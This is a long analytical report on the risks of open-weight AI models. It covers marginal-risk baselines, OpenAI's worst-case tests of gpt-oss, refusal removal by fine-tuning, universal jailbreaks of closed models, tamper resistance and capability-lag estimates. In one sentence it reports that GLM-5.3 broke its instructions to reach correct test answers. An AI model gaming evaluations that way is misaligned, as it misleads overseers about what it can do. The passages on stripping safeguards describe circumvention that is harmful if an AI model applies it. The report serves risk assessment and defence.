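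*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the marginal standard on these grounds. Its author argues that developers can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that if ten companies each increase the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total increase is 10 per cent. That total is correct only if the increases build on one another, and the author accepts in a footnote that overlapping risks do not simply add up. When ten companies publish equally capable models, an attacker who needs only one gains little from the other nine. But when companies keep overtaking each other, as in the table, the increases do accumulate.

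*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen and Alaga, describes two baselines for measuring added risk. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which one they used.

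*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes two policies from February 2025 that use different baselines. Amazon's policy compared a model with public research and existing tools such as internet search, while Microsoft's included open-weight models already in circulation in the baseline.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it attributes 5 points of added risk to the tenth release in the table, although withholding that model would prevent only half a point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed standards are consistent but could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warns that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", and it considers the choice between them an open question.

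Developers could report how much a model increases risk over the latest alternatives, which indicates what withholding it would achieve. They could also report the increase over a fixed baseline, which indicates how much more dangerous the situation has become, and therefore whether governments need to strengthen defences or restrict several models at once.

A policy that compares open models only with the best closed models of the day can miss a growing danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. If closed models improve quickly, an open model could qualify for the lighter checks even though it is far more capable than anything the public could download a year earlier.

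### When an equivalent model already exists

Developers can reply that withholding one model achieves little if attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found in October 2025 that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to rivals' models in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly.

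OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards in such a case would add little risk, and said it would press the US government to regulate.

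Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning is sound only if attackers know about the rival model and can switch to it easily. Some may know only the most famous model, or lack the hardware to run an open one. Using both models together must also give attackers no extra advantage. Williams and colleagues think that condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

A company must also be able to tell that the rival model is equivalent. Assessing even its own models is hard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections while still working out whether the model needed them. Outsiders know even less about a rival's closed model, and the rival can strengthen its safeguards at any time.

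The argument that a new open-weight model adds little risk is strongest when an equivalent model is already open, because anyone can download and test the existing model and nobody can withdraw it.

Measuring each model's added risk against the other models available can excuse all of them, even if they are dangerous. Meta's policy of February 2025 treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies publish equally dangerous models, the catastrophe could happen with only one of them, so neither model meets the definition.

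Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to a case of asbestos exposure. A miner works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that the miner would have developed cancer anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable.

The NTIA cautioned that a release is not wise just because equally unsafe rivals exist. It argued for using marginal risk so that open and closed models would be treated equally, which a government could also achieve by tightening the rules for both. The agency wanted the risks from both managed, though not necessarily by the same means.

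Other industries also make such comparisons. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which makes good practice the minimum. But when AI companies compare themselves with their rivals, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

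### The International AI Safety Report

The marginal standard gained wide support despite these problems. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts, found that a "high-level consensus" had emerged since May 2024 in favour of judging greater openness by its marginal risk. Kapoor and Bommasani were in the writing group, so its endorsement of their approach was not entirely independent.

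The experts attached the condition that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk is tolerable and keep that limit stable, so that small additions do not build up unnoticed. They also thought that strengthening society's defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. In the series of ten releases, better defences would reduce the attacker's success at every step, including with models that nobody can withdraw.

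The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved about marginal risk, calling it "one approach" and adding that estimating how a system will change risk after its release is complex.

The baseline also differs between the two editions. The 2025 definition gives existing non-AI technology as its example, although the main text also mentions closed models. The 2026 definition includes existing AI models as well as other technologies, so a new model may appear to add less risk under that definition.

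## How capable is an open-weight model without its safeguards?

Whichever baseline analysts choose, they also need to know what an attacker could do with the new model. A developer cannot find this out by testing only the version it plans to publish, because an attacker can alter that version before using it. In 2025 OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss model for misuse before releasing the weights, and judged that the release would add little risk. That judgement was reasonable relative to other open models of the time, but it is less certain relative to closed models, because that comparison depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work.

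### Why testing the released version is not enough

A model scores zero on any question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. The retrained version scored higher than human experts. Someone who saw only the first result might have thought the model lacked dangerous knowledge.

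In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it in biochemistry and cyber operations for two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that it widened as the models grew. Larger models have more dangerous knowledge for their refusals to hide, so tests of released versions, which still have their safeguards, are likely to become more misleading as models improve.

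Copies of open-weight models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's report on a July 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse, found almost no guardrails on such copies. An attacker may therefore only need to know how to run a model that someone else has altered, not how to retrain one.

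A worst-case evaluation tests a model as an attacker might alter it. Testers first decide what kind of attacker to imitate, including the attacker's skills and budget. They then remove the model's refusals, train it further in the dangerous subject, and give it tools the attacker would have, such as a web browser. They test it mostly on proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills as dangerous ones. Finally, they compare its scores with those of human experts and other models.

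"Worst-case" is a slight overstatement. The result is the most capability that one team managed to get out of the model, and a better team, or the same team with later methods, might get more.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company released in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could extensively retrain a model like gpt-oss but could not build one from scratch. To imitate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

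OpenAI retrained one version of the model only to remove its refusals. That version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Other versions also received specialist training to make them as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all the altered weights private and published only a general account of the training.

The team compared the results with those of three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on DeepSeek's model, to estimate how much an open model would gain from browsing the web. The closed model they used for comparison was OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse, and the hacking tests used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

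OpenAI also used o3 to judge how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a level of capability called High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. However, it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the level was not far off.

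### The biology results

The main biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge as well as facts. The expert benchmarks in the table were calculated in different ways, so percentages can't be compared between rows. The last two columns are for gpt-oss after the specialist training.

| Test | Task | Expert benchmark | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
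| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates | Worse | Clearly better |

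The retrained model wrote better answers about biological threats than the experts did, but it was worse than they were at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task. This is somewhat reassuring, because a beginner in a laboratory would mostly need help when something went wrong.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The tests did not include the other two open rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, because they came out too late.

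Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. Somebody with much less money than the imagined, well-funded attacker might therefore get a good part of the same benefit.

### The cyber results

For hacking, the team used "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these and tested it on professional-level challenges kept out of the training. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Other attempts to raise the score added at most four percentage points.

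The team also tested the models on five small cyber ranges, one involving an imitation online shop. Every model, including o3, failed all of them unless the testers gave it hints.

An attacker can also have a model attempt the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker looking for flaws in a copy of public software on his own machines, but would probably give him away on a live network.

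Most of the failures came from general weaknesses of AI agents rather than anything specific to hacking. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Developers have worked hard to correct these weaknesses for commercial reasons. Kimi K3 has since completed a whole simulated attack by itself, so the cyber half of OpenAI's study is now a poor guide to what open models can do.

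Developers now also do some of the specialist training themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 therefore gets the kind of training that OpenAI had assumed attackers would have to do at their own expense.

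### How OpenAI reached "minimal marginal risk"

Wallace and colleagues concluded from the biology results that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". They thought the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology without substantially advancing it. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss when neither could browse the web. The retrained version usually scored slightly higher than any other open model, but it was weaker than o3 on most tests.

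The comparison was uneven because OpenAI retrained its own model but not its rivals' models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retrained gpt-oss scores 55 on a test and a rival model scores 50 as released, a measured difference of 5 points. If the same retraining would have raised the rival model's score to 54, the real difference is 1 point.

OpenAI therefore underestimated the baseline set by rival open models, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. But the error supports their conclusion about marginal risk, because it made gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was. More worryingly, if retraining would have improved the rivals too, the public already faced more danger from open models than their published scores indicated, and OpenAI's study does not measure how much more.

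Other errors could work in the opposite direction. A determined attacker might get more from gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used a fairly small amount of training data and simple tools, and did not add back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and retrain. If gpt-oss is easier to use than competing models, it could give more people the same abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month.

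"Minimal" also does not fit well with the results on TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the retrained gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin. Biologists wrote this test from procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online. It is arguably the best of the four main tests of practical laboratory help, and gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the other open models on it.

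A different problem with the o3 comparison is that it can hide the risk that open weights add. OpenAI used a version of o3 that never refuses, in effect assuming that attackers could get past all of o3's safeguards without losing any of its abilities. Wallace and colleagues described this as an upper limit on what jailbreaking could achieve. It is a sensible way to compare the two models' capabilities.

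Suppose, as an invented example, that o3 scores 60 without refusals and retrained gpt-oss scores 55. If o3's safeguards limit an attacker to 30 points' worth of help, gpt-oss gives him 25 points more than he had before, even though it is the less capable model. The size of the added risk therefore depends on how much help an attacker can get from o3 with its safeguards in place, which OpenAI did not measure in this study.

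Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small advances could eventually bring open models to the High level. They thought even small open models might reach it if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What outside reviewers could check

Outside review matters here because OpenAI was testing its own product. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. For example, it added training on mistakes in laboratory procedures and corrected a version of the ProtocolQA benchmark that had overstated the models' scores.

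METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that passed it as well might have counted as High. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, but the company replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to High.

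The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider what would happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account before publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but said its conclusions had not changed.

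### How common these tests are

Despite these limits, OpenAI's study was unusually thorough for an open-weight release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. For the research organisation RAND, they reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four standards of their own. One family met all four, and most met none.

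A model whose developer met none of the standards is not necessarily dangerous, but the developers of most open models from that period did not design their tests to account for the risks of open weights. This also limits what anyone can conclude about the next release, because worst-case results for a new model have to be compared with worst-case results for existing ones.

Some evidence comes from independent researchers. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in an interview that her team had tested several open-weight models for biological risks. She said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could remove them.

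Guerra did not name the models in the interview or give scores or costs, so we can't tell from her remarks how capable the altered models were or which closed models they matched. Her remarks do suggest that an attacker who only wants to remove refusals need not be as wealthy as the one OpenAI considered. She also cautioned that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. Her team can test parts of that process, but she said it was very hard to test the risk from beginning to end.

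Some developers have begun to allow time for safety work between finishing a model and publishing it. Axios reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights so that it could test and strengthen the safety controls. Selected security partners would get access during the delay. Two weeks is enough for some useful tests, but it is a short time to imitate an attacker who can work on the model for months.

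### How well closed models' safeguards hold

An altered open model would add little risk if attackers could easily get everything they wanted from closed models. The best safeguards on closed models appear to make that much harder, but safeguards vary a great deal between companies.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with closed models in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by only a few months on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive cyber tasks or any of the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it on the cyber tasks.

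Users would not need to remove GLM-5.2's refusals to get help with tasks like these. That help could be substantial. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed the model's cyber ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though GLM-5.2 was less reliable. Testing the released version comes closer to a worst-case evaluation for GLM-5.2 than it did for gpt-oss, although further training might still make GLM-5.2 more capable.

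SaferAI's comparison is less informative about Claude. A high refusal rate shows that the model turns away people who ask for help with such tasks, but not how much help a persistent attacker could get by trying many jailbreaks, or how long he could continue before Anthropic closed his account. Estimating marginal risk would require knowing both.

Other closed models have done worse under attack. The Next Web also reported that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, so an attacker does not need a new one each time.

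These results make it misleading to speak of a single closed baseline. An attacker can choose among closed models, so Claude's refusals don't stop him if he can get the same help from Gemini. His baseline is the most useful answer he can get from any closed model, after allowing for the effort and the chance of being caught. One badly protected model can raise that baseline almost as much as several could, if it is capable enough.

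A count of jailbreaks is also only a rough guide. Professional testers may find hundreds that an amateur would never discover, and a developer can block them once it learns of them. An attacker who relies on a jailbreak may therefore lose it partway through a months-long project, whereas he can keep using an altered open model on his own machine for as long as he likes.

The available evidence therefore indicates that people can misuse open models more easily than closed ones, at least where the closed model is well protected. Nobody has yet measured the difference by giving the same attackers the same time and money to work on both. Until someone does, the range of plausible sizes for that difference remains wide, with OpenAI's assumption that safeguards on closed models provide no protection at one end and SaferAI's failed attempt to finish its test at the other.

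### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Developers of open-weight models could narrow this margin by making the altered model less capable. For example, they could filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less dangerous information even after someone removes its refusals.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with disappointing results. It reused the CBRN filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut the data from several biology collections by about half. To test whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well in biology.

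The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the biology data, and halving that data still leaves a great deal to learn from. Wallace and colleagues suggested that if having less biology data made little difference, attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

Other researchers have had more success with filtering training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The paper suggests that removing material on an entire scientific field gives more lasting protection than removing a narrow topic or filtering out a tendency, such as rudeness. In one of these experiments, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents.

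Cyber skills are harder to filter because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot filtered it, which is consistent with that difficulty. Removing much more of that ability might also make a model worse at ordinary programming.

Filtering is also less effective when a model can search the web. If a missing fact is in a published paper, the model may be able to look it up and reason about it. Web browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology tests, so testers should try filtered models both with and without a browser. Filtering is likely to work best on knowledge that is scattered or hard to find, or that a model must learn from many examples to use well.

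### Resistance to retraining

Attackers can also try to train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering makes this harder, but Casper said that current techniques withstand only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights in response to a batch of examples. An attacker with a budget close to the one OpenAI imagined could afford far more steps.

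Specialised biological tools have a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI systems may help people restore abilities that developers deliberately left out of such tools, or find other tools that do the same job.

Some researchers are trying to train models so that their safeguards survive later fine-tuning, a property called tamper resistance. The leading developers had not adopted it as of November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for the open weights of Meta, xAI, Z.ai or Alibaba. Guerra called such safeguards the ideal but thought it unclear whether anyone would ever achieve them.

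Safeguards probably can't be made completely tamper-resistant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently expensive and difficult. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that this retraining is becoming easier as AI agents learn to do the engineering. Attackers with enough money may soon be able to do it without an expert.

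Making a model's dangerous abilities more expensive to restore can still help. Suppose it cost $500,000 instead of $500. Most individuals could no longer afford it, but some governments and criminal groups could. The protection would last until one of them shared the altered weights, after which anyone could get them for free. Tamper resistance therefore has to deter the richest attacker who is willing to share the weights, which is much harder than deterring the average attacker.

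Even imperfect filtering can change the comparison with closed models. If an altered open model can provide less information about a dangerous subject than a jailbroken closed model, a serious attacker has a reason to prefer the closed one, whose developer has a chance of noticing him. To find out whether a particular filter achieves this, testers would need to retrain filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model with equal budgets. Moonshot has already trained both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could measure how much retraining it takes to close the gap between them.

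## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match a new ability in closed models. During the lag, people can use that ability only through a service whose developer can enforce safeguards. The NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to keep measuring it.

The lag can also help defenders, because a software company with access to the best closed model can find and fix flaws in its own products before attackers have an equally good model of their own. But defenders have less time than the full lag if the closed model's safeguards fail, because an attacker who can jailbreak that model can use its abilities from the day it is released.

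In 2026, most estimates of the lag in cyber operations fell between four and seven months. Estimates for general ability varied more, from about two to eight months.

### Calculating a lag

The usual method is to find the oldest closed model that is at least as good as the open one. Raschka does this in four steps:

1. Give every model the same tests and combine the results into one score.
2. Note the day on which the open model's weights became public.
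3. Look back for the first publicly available closed model with the same score or a higher one.
4. Count the days between the two releases.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and Raschka put the lag at 93 days. Both figures are correct. The first is how long that level of ability was available only from a closed model. The second is how long before 3 December a closed model had reached the level of the best open one, so it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a stronger open model.

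The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at release has not followed a steady trend. Raschka counts 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The measured lag also depends on which release dates are compared. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Closed models can also reach selected customers before the public. Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model about two weeks early, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores even earlier with models they kept private. Comparisons with models on sale therefore probably understate how far open-weight models trail the best model in existence.

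### The UK comparison on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 but did not publish an estimate of the open-weight lag until July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models.

One part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw, breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Every model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per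 attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, so the result doesn't depend on the smaller token budget. The result is least certain for the hardest work because the main comparison included only eight expert tasks.

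AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range on which the UK and US institutes later tested Kimi K3. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

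AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the range. AISI's earlier internal tests found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag probably did narrow, but AISI gives only the overall spread for those earlier tests, and the 2026 figure comes from two models.

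It is unclear why the open models fell further behind on the long attack. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI's results don't settle the matter, since a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI has few ranges, so it also considers the range weaker evidence than the 70 tasks.

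The open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

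An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model fails at random, since one success may be enough, but they don't help much if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It did not retrain them, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

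### Kimi K3 and the most serious attacks

AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights were public. Its preliminary assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not estimate the lag in months, but it shows how quickly the best open model changed. Kimi K3 got six steps further on the range, on average, than GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier.

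UK AISI / CAISI also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model gets credit for each stage it completes in turning a flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The most serious stage lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

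A lag based on the total score would miss that difference, because Kimi K3 earned its points on the earlier stages. Kimi K3 might look equal to an older closed model with a similar total. The lag in the ability that matters most to a victim had not ended, so nobody could yet say how long it would be.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI combines results from many tests with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. From the pattern of successes and failures, it estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is, using this formula:

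*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a points scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

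CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score was 28 points. Closed models gained roughly 460 points over those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so the margin equals only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had committed to its own set of tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. They scored 97 and 100 per cent on a public set of school mathematics problems, which can't reveal much of a gap because nearly every model does well on it.

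CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model trailed closed models by less time in hacking than in general ability. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI's hacking result agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, although the two institutes used different tests.

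### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI appears to have found a longer cyber lag than either institute. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) rated GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI, their index combines about fifteen tests, which mostly involve building attacks from software flaws. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

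But Lee and Barry counted back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from the release, as AISI does, gives a lag of about five months. That is within AISI's range, so the two organisations disagree much less than their headlines suggest.

Differences in the tests are harder to reconcile. The table below shows how far the same two open models lagged at release. It includes figures from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matched models by their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability.

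| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests reported by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range (AISI) | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
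| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

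Public tests tend to give shorter lags than private ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a test they have seen. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap is larger than Epoch's index suggests.

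Testers who check only the final answer can also overestimate a model's skill, because the model may have broken its instructions to reach that answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing this.

The measured gap also depends on how much computing the models are allowed to use. A study by Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Two testers who give closed models different token budgets may therefore match the same open model with closed models released months apart. CAISI avoids this in its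 general comparison by giving every model the same token budget and supporting software.

Most estimates also assume that people can run the best open model. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated a general lag of 4.4 months, but Tom's Hardware noted that the estimate was based on models running on hosted services. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An amateur who uses only their own computer therefore has to wait longer for the same capability than a criminal group that can rent a data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading ones within a year.

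### A shorter lag can hide a wider gap

Months are a poor unit for comparing abilities when the speed of progress changes. Lyptus found that open models were about 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber tasks, and that the length of task AI could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The size of the gap follows from those two numbers:

*ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

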